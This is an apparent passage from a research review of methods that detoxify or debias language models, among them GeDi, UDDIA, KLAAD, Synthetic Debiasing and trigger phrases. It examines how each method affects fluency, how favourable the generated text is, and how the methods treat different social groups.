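On non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 44% to 17% with the strictest training filter, to 5% with the output filter, and to 1% with all three methods together.

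Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. The team collected about 300 texts for each setting, oversampling those with high scores, and had at least three people rate each text. Among texts that Perspective API scored above 0.75, raters judged most of those from strongly detoxified models non-toxic. High scores had become so rare that the sample for all three methods combined included only three texts in the top range.

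Many of the false alarms mentioned a social group. In the original model's output, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts and 4.1% of those that Perspective API flagged as toxic. With the strictest training filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged texts. The share of flagged texts containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The filter had removed much of the truly toxic text, so false alarms could make up more of the remaining flagged texts even if the model wrote about gay people or Muslims no more often than before. One member of the team read 50 texts as a rough check and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

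Some of the flagged texts were positive. An enthusiastic anniversary greeting to a gay family scored 0.89, and a description of someone as a "proud, and articulate, member of the LGBT community" scored 0.52. The output filter used a different classifier with a far stricter cut-off of 0.01. If that classifier made similar mistakes, the filter would usually discard such texts in favour of text that didn't mention gay people.

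### Text that the model can no longer predict

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether detoxification made the model worse at predicting text about particular groups. They measured its loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on Wikipedia sentences from BOLD. Before detoxification, the loss was almost the same for sentences about actresses (3.414) and male actors (3.412). Filtering the training data raised it for both, but more for actresses. The model originally predicted sentences about Hispanic and Latino Americans best, with a loss of 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised the loss the most for this group.

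These results come from filtering the training data, so they do not show that changing word probabilities during generation has the same effect. The output filter raised the loss by similar amounts for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13. But loss is a poor test of an output filter, because Welbl and colleagues proved that if the filter's chance of accepting any given text is at least ε, it can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n, where n is the length of the text in tokens.

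Suppose a badly biased filter accepts a text about an actress only once in 100 million times. For a text of 100 tokens, the formula gives a maximum rise in loss of 0.18, so perplexity would rise by at most 20% even though the system would almost never write about actresses. A small increase in loss therefore doesn't rule out harm to a group, although a large increase is evidence of it.

Xu and colleagues found much larger effects from a method that works word by word. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, trained a smaller language model to write both toxic and non-toxic text. By comparing its predictions in the two modes, the program estimates how likely the text is to be non-toxic if a given word comes next:

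new probability ∝ base probability × (probability that the text is non-toxic)^ω

A higher ω makes the intervention stronger, and a further step removes some low-scoring words altogether. Krause and colleagues had people rate 100 texts from each version. Average toxicity fell from 1.45 to 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3, and linguistic quality did not decline.

Those prompts came from the same kind of online comments as the training data. Xu and colleagues instead used pairs of non-toxic tweets with the same content, one in African American English and one in white-aligned English, which is closer to white Americans' usage. Without detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English tweets as on the white-aligned ones. At the strongest GeDi setting they tested, the perplexity on the African American English tweets was almost 400 times that on the white-aligned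 ones.

Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to each token. The original model therefore typically gave tokens in African American English about a third of the probability that it gave those in white-aligned English, and the strongly detoxified model gave them about one four-hundredth. This is an extreme setting, but the gap widened with stronger detoxification for every method whose perplexity was measured.

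Text that mentions minorities also became harder to predict. PPLM multiplied perplexity on non-toxic tweets by 2.1 for those in white-aligned English and by 4.3 for those that named a minority. Abuse in the tweets can't explain the higher figure, because Xu and colleagues had removed those that Perspective API rated as toxic.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from ordinary GPT-2, using 50 prompts in African American English and 50 in white-aligned English. All the methods reduced toxicity, but the detoxified models tended to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. When judging which continuation stayed on topic, workers preferred GeDi's half as often for those prompts as for the ones in white-aligned English.

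Welbl and colleagues compared human and classifier ratings of their models' continuations of tweets in the two dialects. With the strictest training filter, prompts in African American English had a 22% chance of at least one continuation that the classifier rated toxic, compared with 14% for prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found little toxicity in either case, with average scores of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who relied on the classifier might detoxify the model even more strongly to remove a difference that people didn't see.

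### Lowering toxicity and the gender gap together

Some researchers have changed word probabilities to make a model treat groups alike, which toxicity filters don't try to do. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced A-INLP (autoregressive iterative nullspace projection). A language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers. A-INLP trains a simple classifier to predict from those numbers whether the text is about a man or a woman, then removes the information the classifier used. After several rounds, the numbers should contain little information about gender. The model predicts the next word from the altered numbers, and A-INLP mixes this prediction with the original one, giving the altered version more weight when gendered words are likely.

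A-INLP finds gendered words automatically, and some are favourable. Its list for men includes "president" and "greatest", and its list for women includes "glamour" and "vivacious". It therefore weakens the link between gender and some compliments as well as some insults. This could make "greatest" more common for women, less common for men, or both.

Yang and colleagues combined debiasing and detoxification in a method called UDDIA. Its objective uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps predict another. If "nurse" is more likely after "the woman" than after "the man", the word gives some information about gender. UDDIA adjusts a small set of the model's parameters during generation so that each word gives as little information about gender as possible and is unlikely to be toxic.

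Yang and colleagues show that, in an idealised case, UDDIA's objective mixes the word probabilities for the two groups. If "brilliant" had a probability of 4% for men and 2% for women, an equal mix would give 3% for both, leaving the average unchanged. For toxicity, the objective gives almost all the weight to non-toxic text. With a perfect classifier, the probabilities of the remaining words would rise in proportion, as with the ideal blocklist. In practice, UDDIA estimates gender from word associations and toxicity from an imperfect classifier, so the effect on favourable words could differ.

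UDDIA-u is the version of UDDIA that combines debiasing and detoxification. To test both goals at once, Yang and colleagues took 175 prompts containing gendered words from RealToxicityPrompts and made a copy of each with the gender swapped.

| Method | Toxicity probability | Toxicity gap | Regard gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, untreated | 71.4% | 20.6 | 0.81 | 24.6 |
| Self-debiasing | 60.0% | 29.7 | 0.85 | 28.1 |
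| A-INLP | 36.0% | 35.4 | 0.40 | 87.0 |
| DExperts | 19.7% | 20.0 | 0.87 | 30.8 |
| UDDIA-u | 10.0% | 15.4 | 0.24 | 22.7 |

*Figures from Yang and colleagues, rounded. Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of several continuations of a prompt is toxic. Gaps compare the two genders.*

DExperts made toxic text much rarer but barely changed the toxicity gap. A-INLP halved both the toxicity probability and the regard gap, but the toxicity gap grew from 20.6 to 35.4 and the writing became much worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that A-INLP's adjustments didn't transfer to these prompts. In a separate test, their human raters gave A-INLP's text 2.03 out of 5 for fluency and GPT-2's text 4.03. Liang and colleagues reported almost no loss of clarity in their test on prompts about religion, so the result seems to depend heavily on the prompts.

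UDDIA-u did best on all four measures, but a smaller regard gap doesn't show whether favourable text rose or fell. The same is true of the sentiment gap, which fell from 2.84 to 1.45 in a separate test of UDDIA's debiasing part.

Liang and colleagues report the gaps between genders separately for positive, neutral and negative regard, which is more informative than a single combined gap. On prompts about how people view someone, A-INLP cut the gap in negative regard from 0.160 to 0.003 and the gap in positive regard from 0.026 to 0.004. These differences don't show how much favourable text the model produces for either gender.

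### Favourable text about each group

The experiments show that suppressing toxicity can damage fluency and make a model worse at handling text by or about minorities. Their main results don't include the share of text about each group that was favourable before and after the intervention. For example, Welbl and colleagues used BOLD to test how well their models predicted human-written sentences, but did not score the regard of the text the models generated from the same prompts.

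Even those shares would not show a drop in how often a model mentions a group. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 texts a model writes mention gay people, and four of those 10 are favourable. If detoxification halves the number of mentions without changing their tone, five texts will mention gay people and two of those will be favourable. The favourable share is still 40%, but half the favourable texts are gone. Demographic prompts can't reveal this loss because they already name the group, so researchers would also have to count how often the model mentions each group when the prompt doesn't.

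Liu and colleagues came closest to testing favourable text directly in a second experiment, which used DExperts to control sentiment. They chose 5,000 prompts that GPT-2 continued positively about half the time. Subtracting an anti-expert trained on negative film reviews raised the share of positive continuations from 50.0% to 60.7%. Adding an expert trained on positive reviews, with a higher α, raised it to 94.5%. On 2,500 prompts that GPT-2 had always continued negatively, the positive share was 4.4% with the anti-expert alone and 36.4% with both models. Pushing the model away from negative text therefore made its output positive much less often than pushing it towards positive text as well.

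The prompts weren't about social groups, and the classifier labeled every text either positive or negative. Any text that stopped being negative therefore counted as positive, even if it was neutral. The number of positive texts lost per negative text removed was therefore always −1, so this experiment could not have detected flattening.

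## Training a model to treat groups alike

DExperts and self-debiasing adjust a model's word probabilities during text generation. Other methods retrain the model so that its output changes less when the prompt names a different group. Most of these retraining methods set no target for how favourable the model's text should be once it treats the groups alike.

### Equal at any level

Suppose the average sentiment of a model's text is a for one group and b for another. A simple penalty for unequal treatment is:

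penalty = ½ × (a − b)²

Training adjusts the model to reduce this number. If c is the midpoint of the two averages and g is the gap between them, then a = c + g/2 and b = c − g/2, and the penalty is ½ × g². The penalty depends only on the gap, so it is the same whether the model writes warmly or coldly about both groups. Averages of 0.6 and 0.4 give a penalty of 0.02, which falls to zero if both averages become 0.6, 0.5 or 0.

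In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked out how a penalty of this form changes a model during training, using response-quality scores instead of sentiment scores. The penalty pushes the higher average down and the lower one up with equal force. If both responded equally, averages of 0.6 and 0.4 would meet at 0.5. But the model uses the same parameters to write about both groups, so a change that closes the gap can also move both averages in the same direction.

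In practice, researchers combine the penalty with a second objective, usually predicting ordinary text well. The level then depends on that objective and on the training data. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use the term "levelling down" for fairness achieved by making every group worse off, or by bringing better-off groups down to the level of the worst-off. They were writing about decisions such as cancer screening, where a system can level down by missing more cancers in one group solely to match its record in another.

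### Matching sentiment across swapped prompts

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), most of them at DeepMind, made an early attempt to apply such a penalty to generated text in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*. They wrote ten sentence openings for each of three attributes: country, occupation and first name. One opening for occupation was "My friend is a/an ___, and we". They filled the blanks with 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 names, sampled 1,000 continuations of each prompt, and used classifiers to score each continuation's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

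To compare two prompts, they calculated the Wasserstein-1 distance between the two sets of scores. For any threshold between 0 and 1, some share of each prompt's continuations scores above it. The distance is the difference between those shares, averaged over all thresholds:

distance = average over τ of |share above τ for prompt 1 − share above τ for prompt 2|

Suppose half the continuations about bakers score 0.4 and half score 0.8, while half of those about accountants score 0.2 and half score 0.8. For thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, all the baker texts score above the threshold but only half the accountant texts do. At every other threshold the shares are equal, so the distance is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Huang and colleagues found a distance of 0.13 in GPT-2's real continuations, which were more positive about bakers.

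This measure detects differences that a comparison of averages would miss. If half the texts about one group score 0 and half score 1, while every text about another group scores 0.5, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.5. The measure does not reflect how high the scores are overall, so lowering every score by 0.1 for both groups would leave the distance unchanged, as long as no score fell below zero.

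One of the team's three classifiers counts positive and negative opinion words and gives a score of 0.5 to any text that contains neither. A model that stopped using opinion words would therefore have a distance of zero between every pair of prompts, which is the best possible result.

### Two penalties on the model's internal state

Sampling thousands of continuations at every training step would take too much computing power. Huang and colleagues instead compared the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers with which it represents the text so far. They first trained a language model normally, then continued training it on texts that mention one of the chosen countries, occupations or names, with an added penalty:

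total loss = prediction loss + λ × difference between the original and swapped text

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which the team calculated in two ways:

- **Embedding regularisation** compares the hidden states directly. It averages the last two layers for each version of the text and measures the angle between the results.
- **Sentiment regularisation** first passes both hidden states through a small sentiment classifier and compares what comes out. Differences that have nothing to do with sentiment can then remain, at least if the classifier is good.

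The team trained that small classifier only on strongly positive and strongly negative text, because adding neutral examples made the method work worse. The classifier therefore had no examples for learning the difference between neutral text and mild praise.

Both penalties reduced the distances, and stronger penalties generally reduced them further. Human ratings were consistent with this. Sentiment regularisation cut the distance from 0.333 to 0.056 for prompts about an accountant and a designer, and from 0.291 to 0.155 for "Libya is" and "Iceland is". Each distance was calculated from 50 sentences per prompt. Two samples of that size would typically be about 0.06 apart by chance even if the model treated both occupations identically, so the gap between accountant and designer may have closed completely.

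The continuations also became less relevant to the prompt. These are the results for occupations, using a model with 708 million parameters that the team had trained on news articles:

| Penalty | Perplexity | Continuations related to the prompt | Continuations that mention the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Sentiment, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment, λ = 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |
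| Embedding, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |

*Figures from Huang and colleagues. A continuation counts as related if an automatic measure of its similarity to the prompt exceeds 0.4.*

At the strongest embedding penalty shown, the share of continuations related to the given occupation fell by two thirds, while perplexity rose by only 3%. Perplexity barely changed even on articles that mention an occupation, because the occupation affects only a few of the words and a model that ignores it can still predict nearly all the rest. The drop in related continuations was even larger for first names in a model trained on Wikipedia, where the share that mentioned the name fell from 53.5% to 0.2%.

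Mild penalties reduced relevance less. For countries, sentiment regularisation with λ = 10 barely changed the share of related continuations, which fell from 33.9% to 33.7%. At a similar level of relevance, sentiment regularisation produced smaller distances than embedding regularisation.

Huang and colleagues report a drift towards generic text. With an embedding penalty of λ = 1,000, the model wrote almost the same continuation for a new sheriff as for a new designer, and the text had nothing to do with either job. They don't report average sentiment or the share of positive text, so their results don't show whether the model also became more neutral in tone.

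### Aligning attention

Kim, Lee and Lee (2025) do report average scores for each group for a more recent method, *KLAAD*. They retrained three models with between two and three billion parameters, including Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Their method adjusts attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes to the model's representation of the text.

They chose attention after comparing 1,357 pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without. In 48% of the pairs, the largest difference in attention involved the word that carried the bias, compared with 9% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of prejudice than it seems, because the sentences in each pair differ mainly in such words, and an unprejudiced model would probably also process those words differently.

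The training data comes from StereoSet, a collection of sentences in sets of three. One set describes a male as "a dominant person" (the stereotype), "a sensitive person" (the anti-stereotype) and "a donuts person" (unrelated nonsense). KLAAD combines three losses:

total loss = λ₁ × prediction loss + λ₂ × attention loss + λ₃ × triplet loss

The **prediction loss** averages how poorly the model predicts the stereotype and how poorly it predicts the anti-stereotype. It is meant to keep the model fluent, but it also trains the model to write stereotypes.

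The **attention loss** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attention weights for the two sentences, which is zero when the weights are identical. For each position, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the anti-stereotype's weight to the stereotype's, multiplies it by the anti-stereotype's weight and adds up the results. If the weights on two words are 0.5 and 0.5 for the anti-stereotype and 0.8 and 0.2 for the stereotype, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22.

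The **triplet loss** uses the squared distances between the hidden states of the three sentences:

triplet loss = max(0, distance from stereotype to anti-stereotype − distance from stereotype to nonsense + margin)

The loss is zero when the nonsense sentence is farther from the stereotype than the anti-stereotype is, by at least the margin. Otherwise, the loss pulls the stereotype and anti-stereotype together and pushes the nonsense sentence away.

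None of the three losses refers to sentiment. For Llama-3.2-3B, Kim and colleagues weighted the prediction loss at 0.7 and the other two at 0.15 each, and trained the model for one pass over about 3,900 sets of sentences.

### Less joy as well as less anger

Kim and colleagues then generated text from BOLD's prompts. They scored sentiment from −1 to 1 with VADER, and used word lists to score joy, anger, sadness, fear and disgust from 0 to 1. They compared KLAAD with several earlier methods. In this table of results for gender, the first number in each cell is for men and the second is for women:

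| Model | Sentiment | Joy | Anger | Sadness | Fear | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, untreated | 0.28 / 0.35 | 0.27 / 0.37 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Gender-swapped training text | 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Dropout | 0.26 / 0.33 | 0.26 / 0.34 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.10 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.04 |
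| Synthetic Debiasing, targeted | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.38 / 0.36 | 0.07 / 0.08 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.07 / 0.06 |
| Synthetic Debiasing, general | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| FineDeb | 0.17 / 0.32 | 0.27 / 0.41 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.09 / 0.06 |
| KLAAD | 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.02 |

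*Figures from Kim and colleagues. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the model during training.*

With KLAAD, sentiment fell by 39% for men and 34% for women, and joy fell by 30% for men and 41% for women. Anger, sadness and fear fell by larger percentages, between 57% and 73%. The gap in sentiment between men and women barely changed, from 0.07 to 0.06. The gap in joy narrowed from 0.10 to 0.03, but only because joy fell more for women, who started with the higher score. (The percentages and gaps are calculated from the table.)

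The fall in average sentiment implies a substantial loss of positive language. Average sentiment, like mean regard, is a positive part minus a negative part. If the negative part shrank, as the emotion scores suggest, the positive part must have shrunk by more for the average to fall. The averages alone aren't enough to calculate how much positive language was lost for each unit of negative language removed.

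Valence, which measures how pleasant the words in a text are, hardly changed for men (0.26 to 0.25) but fell from 0.25 to 0.20 for women. The formula for the emotion scores may partly explain this, because it leaves out words with no emotional rating. A continuation scores zero for joy only if none of its words has a joy rating. Shorter continuations are less likely to include a word with an emotional rating, so a method that made the model write less would lower every emotion score. Kim and colleagues don't report the length of the continuations.

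It is also unclear which part of KLAAD caused the change. Kim and colleagues removed each of the three losses in turn, but they tested those versions on question answering and sentence preferences, not on BOLD. The attention loss might weaken the model's response to emotive words. The model might also have learned the plain style of StereoSet's short sentences, in which case ordinary training on them would have had a similar effect.

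Kim and colleagues count scores closer to zero as better, so they present these falls as a success. Even if neutral text is the right aim, this rule can rate different emotional changes equally. KLAAD and FineDeb tie for the best sentiment score for men, at 0.17, but KLAAD's text had less joy and less anger than the untreated model's, while FineDeb's had as much joy and more anger and fear.

The results also provide little evidence about toxicity, which Kim and colleagues did not measure. They acknowledge that KLAAD doesn't address toxicity or hate speech. BOLD's gender prompts are about actors, so a continuation can score high on fear or sadness just by describing a horror film or a death. Lower scores therefore mean less negative emotion, but not necessarily less hostile text.

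### Race and religion

The same pattern appears in the results for race and religion, where average sentiment fell for every group. Each cell in this table gives the score before and after KLAAD:

| Group | Sentiment | Joy | Four negative emotions, added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.32 → 0.24 | 0.34 → 0.14 |
| African American | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.31 → 0.18 | 0.40 → 0.17 |
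| European American | 0.21 → 0.15 | 0.26 → 0.17 | 0.39 → 0.18 |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 0.34 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.16 |
| Christianity | 0.22 → 0.07 | 0.40 → 0.18 | 0.32 → 0.16 |
| Islam | 0.21 → 0.03 | 0.34 → 0.11 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Judaism | 0.28 → 0.07 | 0.28 → 0.12 | 0.26 → 0.09 |
| Buddhism | 0.25 → 0.17 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.21 → 0.07 |
| Sikhism | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.28 → 0.15 | 0.36 → 0.12 |
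| Atheism | 0.14 → 0.01 | 0.32 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.22 |

*Figures from Kim and colleagues. The last column is a calculation. Hinduism, with only 12 prompts, is left out.*

The gap between the highest and lowest average sentiment scores among racial groups narrowed from 0.13 to 0.09, entirely because scores fell. The average score for text about Hispanic and Latino Americans fell by more than half, while the average for text about European Americans, which had started lowest, fell by less than a third.

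For religion, the difference between the highest and lowest scores grew from 0.14 to 0.16, or to 0.21 with Hinduism included. For Christianity, Islam and atheism, joy fell by more than the four negative emotions combined. For Islam, joy fell by two thirds, while anger fell only from 0.08 to 0.06. These figures come from far fewer prompts than those for race and gender, so the differences between religions may be partly noise. The overall fall in sentiment is less likely to be noise, since it also appeared in text about almost every profession. Average sentiment about film and television workers, for example, fell from 0.30 to 0.01.

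### Warmer text with invented careers

Synthetic Debiasing, a method introduced in *ChatGPT Based Data Augmentation for Improved Parameter-Efficient Debiasing of LLMs*, had the opposite effect. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write sentences that contradict stereotypes, then used 500 of them at a time to train small layers added to a model. The targeted version of the method counters one kind of bias, such as racial bias, while the general version lets ChatGPT choose the groups and stereotypes.

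Many of the sentences are flattering. One calls the Scottish community "a beacon of innovation", and another describes a cheerleader as the top student in her calculus class. Han and colleagues found almost no toxicity or negative sentiment in the sentences, but their check would not detect excessive praise.

After Llama-3.2-3B was trained on such sentences, its average sentiment rose to about 0.5 for both men and women. The gap between them shrank from 0.07 to 0.03 with the targeted version and 0.01 with the general one, a better result than KLAAD's. Most negative emotions fell slightly or stayed the same. Judged by these numbers alone, Synthetic Debiasing both reduced the gap and increased favourable text.

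The generated text was often false. Given a BOLD prompt about Jeanne Carmen, an American model and pin-up, the targeted version added that she was "a renowned astronomer in the 1970s and 1980s". The general version said she had a PhD in molecular biology and was a professional salsa dancer. It also called the actor Darryl M. Bell a data scientist and historical novelist, and said the politician Bernie Sanders credited his breakdancing skills to Plato. The models seem to have learned to give an unexpected accomplishment to anyone named in the prompt. Kim and colleagues print only three prompts and don't count how often this happens. KLAAD's continuation about Carmen, which calls her "a very talented guitarist", may not be accurate either.

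Both versions also raised sentiment indiscriminately. On BOLD's prompts about fascism, average sentiment rose from −0.19 to 0.31 with the targeted version and 0.24 with the general one. KLAAD raised it to −0.04.

Han and colleagues could not have found these problems with their main tests, which measure how often a model prefers a stereotype to its opposite and whether it prefers meaningful sentences to nonsense. On one of these tests, CrowS-Pairs, a model ideally prefers the stereotype in 50% of pairs. Untreated Llama-3.2-3B preferred it in 65.5%, compared with 55.6% after targeted Synthetic Debiasing and 64.5% after KLAAD. But Kim and colleagues found that Synthetic Debiasing had strengthened the model's preferences in about 70% of pairs, so the score moved closer to 50% partly because strong preferences in opposite directions cancelled out. KLAAD weakened preferences in 57% of pairs, but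 the average strength of preference fell by only 6%, while average sentiment fell by more than a third.

*FineDeb* (Saravanan, Mullick and colleagues, 2023) is closer to KLAAD in design but had a different result. It used pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they name, and trained a model so that its representations of the two sentences differ no more than the names themselves do. It then used news articles to train the part of the model that predicts words, to restore the model's fluency. In Kim and colleagues' test, FineDeb lowered sentiment much more for men than for women, so the gap widened from 0.07 to 0.15. Fear rose for both, perhaps because of the news articles.

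### Adding a term for the level

FineDeb, KLAAD and Synthetic Debiasing all let the training data determine how much favourable text the model finally produces. A designer could instead make that level part of the training objective, as Demir and colleagues did for response quality. They used an automated process based on a language model to compile about 2,500 pairs of prompts from four public datasets. The prompts in each pair differ only in race or gender. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model on the pairs that should receive equivalent answers. A separate reward model scored each response for quality, and training encouraged high scores while penalising differences in score between the two versions of a prompt.

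The starting model was trained on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person. It treated groups alike but wasn't helpful to any of them. Training for quality alone made it more helpful but less even-handed, partly because the reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt named a white person or a man. Adding the penalty slowed the growth in bias but didn't prevent it, and the model became about as helpful as it did without the penalty.

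A helpful response isn't necessarily a favourable one, so this experiment doesn't show that the model's responses stayed warm. Three other language models judged whether the responses were consistently warm between groups, and two equally cold responses would pass that test. But the same structure could work for favourable text if a regard score replaced the quality score.

Training can also aim for a specified outcome. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) trains models to match a chosen distribution of genders across professions, which can follow real-world figures instead of an equal split. A similar target for regard might be 50% positive, 45% neutral and 5% negative for every group. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates, which each group would have to meet but could exceed. For text, the rule could require that no group's share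 of positive continuations fall below its starting level. A model could still meet that requirement by inventing credentials, such as doctorates, for the people it describes, so the objective would also need a check on accuracy.

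## Adding favourable cues and examples to the prompt

A developer can also influence what a model writes, without retraining it, by adding words to the prompt. Some additions only discourage hostile text, while others supply something favourable, such as a compliment or an example of a person who defies a stereotype. These favourable additions usually make the output more favourable, but it is harder to tell whether the model then treats groups better or simply follows a hint to write praise.

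### Searching for a trigger phrase

In 2020, Sheng and colleagues searched for a trigger phrase, a short string of words that changes a model's continuations when it comes before the prompt. They began with 302 sample texts of known regard: 117 negative, 93 neutral and 92 positive. For each candidate phrase, they calculated how likely the model was to write those samples about each of two groups:

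F(regard, group) = sum of the log probabilities of the samples with that regard, after the phrase and a prompt about the group

They then looked for the phrase with the highest score:

score = α × [F(neutral, group 1) + F(positive, group 1) + F(neutral, group 2) + F(positive, group 2)] − β × [F(negative, group 1) + F(negative, group 2)]

Setting both weights, α and β, to 1 worked best.

Because the score adds logarithms, it measures proportional changes in probability. A phrase gains ln 10, or about 2.3 points, if it makes a positive or neutral sample ten times as likely, or a negative sample one-tenth as likely. The gain from positive and neutral samples is limited because a log probability can't rise above zero. The gain from pushing the probability of negative samples towards zero has no limit, so in principle a phrase could score well just by making them less likely.

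The search starts with "the the the the the the". It replaces one token at a time, choosing the replacement that most improves the score, and stops when no replacement helps. This takes one to two hours on a single graphics card. The resulting phrases, such as "MITkjRole Advent agile pace", are nonsense.

On the smallest version of GPT-2, the triggers narrowed the gaps in negative regard between men and women, between Black and White people, and between gay and straight people. Sheng and colleagues show the positive and neutral shares only as bar charts. The regard classifier was trained on the same dataset that supplied the 302 samples, which could have made the method look more effective than it was, but human raters found similar patterns in a subset of the texts. They also rated the grammar as highly as before.

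The team then tested DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot based on GPT-2. They asked questions such as "What was Shanice known for?", using 80 first names popular among Black or White Americans. One trigger raised mean regard from 0.30 to 0.53 for Black names and from 0.37 to 0.52 for White names, so the gap shrank from 0.07 to 0.01. A second trigger, designed for gender, raised the mean from 0.31 to 0.57 for female names and from 0.35 to 0.57 for male names. The improvement also held for names not used in the trigger search.

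Both groups' average scores rose in each test, so the gaps didn't close through levelling down. The averages alone don't prove that positive replies became more common. For Black names, however, positive replies must have increased if fewer than 23% of the original replies were negative, because turning all of those neutral would have raised the mean by less than 0.23.

In the published examples without the trigger, DialoGPT answered "Fighting people?" about Shanice and called Molly "a great writer and comedian". With the trigger, it called Shanice a professor at MIT and Molly an administrator at a small consulting firm. Sheng and colleagues picked the first two replies by hand to illustrate the bias, so the four replies don't show a trend. They do suggest how the trigger works. It begins with "MIT", which is probably why the reply about Shanice mentions MIT.

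GPT-2's text also echoed its triggers. The trigger for race contained "Leica", a camera brand, and "natureconservancy", and words about photography and nature became common in text about both groups. In one continuation, a Black person was known for "their love of nature". This is favourable, but it reflects the trigger more than the model's associations with Black people.

Triggers can also fail on new prompts. Meta's *ROBBIE* study tested a trigger on GPT-2 XL, and it reduced negative regard on the standard regard templates. But on a much larger set that names hundreds of other identities, such as "the Catholic grandmother", negative regard rose from 18.5% to 20.1%. On ToxiGen, a set of GPT-3-written prompts about minorities, the share of toxic outputs rose from 11.9% to 17.2%.

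### Compliments before the prompt

A trigger can also be an ordinary sentence. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave GPT-3 the opening "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the completions were violent. For Christians, the share was about 15%. The team then put a compliment first, as in "Muslims are hard-working. Two Muslims walked into a". Across 50 positive adjectives, an average of 46% of completions were violent. In a new run with the six most effective adjectives, 20% were.

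Adding "calm" to the prompt made no significant difference, although it is close to the opposite of "violent". "Hard-working" and "luxurious" did better because they changed the subject. After "luxurious", for example, GPT-3 often wrote about money. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not be a general solution because it redirects the text in this way.

They also counted only violence, using a list of keywords, and did not measure favourable text. The list misses a published completion in which two Muslims rob a bank at gunpoint, but counts one in which they order "two shots of vodka" as violent because it contains "shot".

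Researchers have rarely followed up this approach. Asseri, Abdelaziz and Al-Wabil (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims*, reviewed eight studies published between 2021 and 2024, and only Abid and colleagues' tested positive adjectives. A fact about an individual may work as well as a positive adjective. Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to avoid toxic text. It rarely wrote violent completions about "Muslims", but wrote more when prompts used common Muslim names. Names of Muslim celebrities from non-violent fields led to fewer violent completions. The improvement over GPT-3 did not last. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, found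 a much stronger bias in ChatGPT.

In *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) measured how positive GPT-2's text became when the prompt included favourable adjectives. They had the model write 100 stories about each of 193 nationalities, then repeated the test with "hopeful" and "hard-working" before the nationality. They used VADER to score the sentiment of each story from −1 to 1, and for comparison also scored 50 news articles by human writers from or about each country.

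| Countries | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with positive adjectives | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with the most positive stories | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Five with the most negative stories | −0.71 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

*Averages calculated from Venkit and colleagues' figures for each country.*

For Libya, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Tunisia and South Sudan, adding positive adjectives to the prompt raised the average sentiment of GPT-2's text to that of the news articles. For France, Finland, Ireland, San Marino and the United Kingdom, whose stories were already positive, it raised sentiment well above that of the articles. The gap was largest for the United Kingdom, where the stories rose from 0.29 to 0.57 while the articles scored 0.10. News isn't an ideal standard for fiction, but the comparison shows that an adjective that corrects low sentiment for one group can make the text about another too positive.

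Venkit and colleagues also report a fall in sentiment, from 0.495 to 0.351, for the countries with the most internet users. They suggest that the adjectives had "normalized" a positive bias. But 0.495 can't be the group's average, because the highest score in their list of countries is France's 0.375. The reported fall is therefore weak evidence that compliments can reduce favourable text.

### Five techniques from psychology

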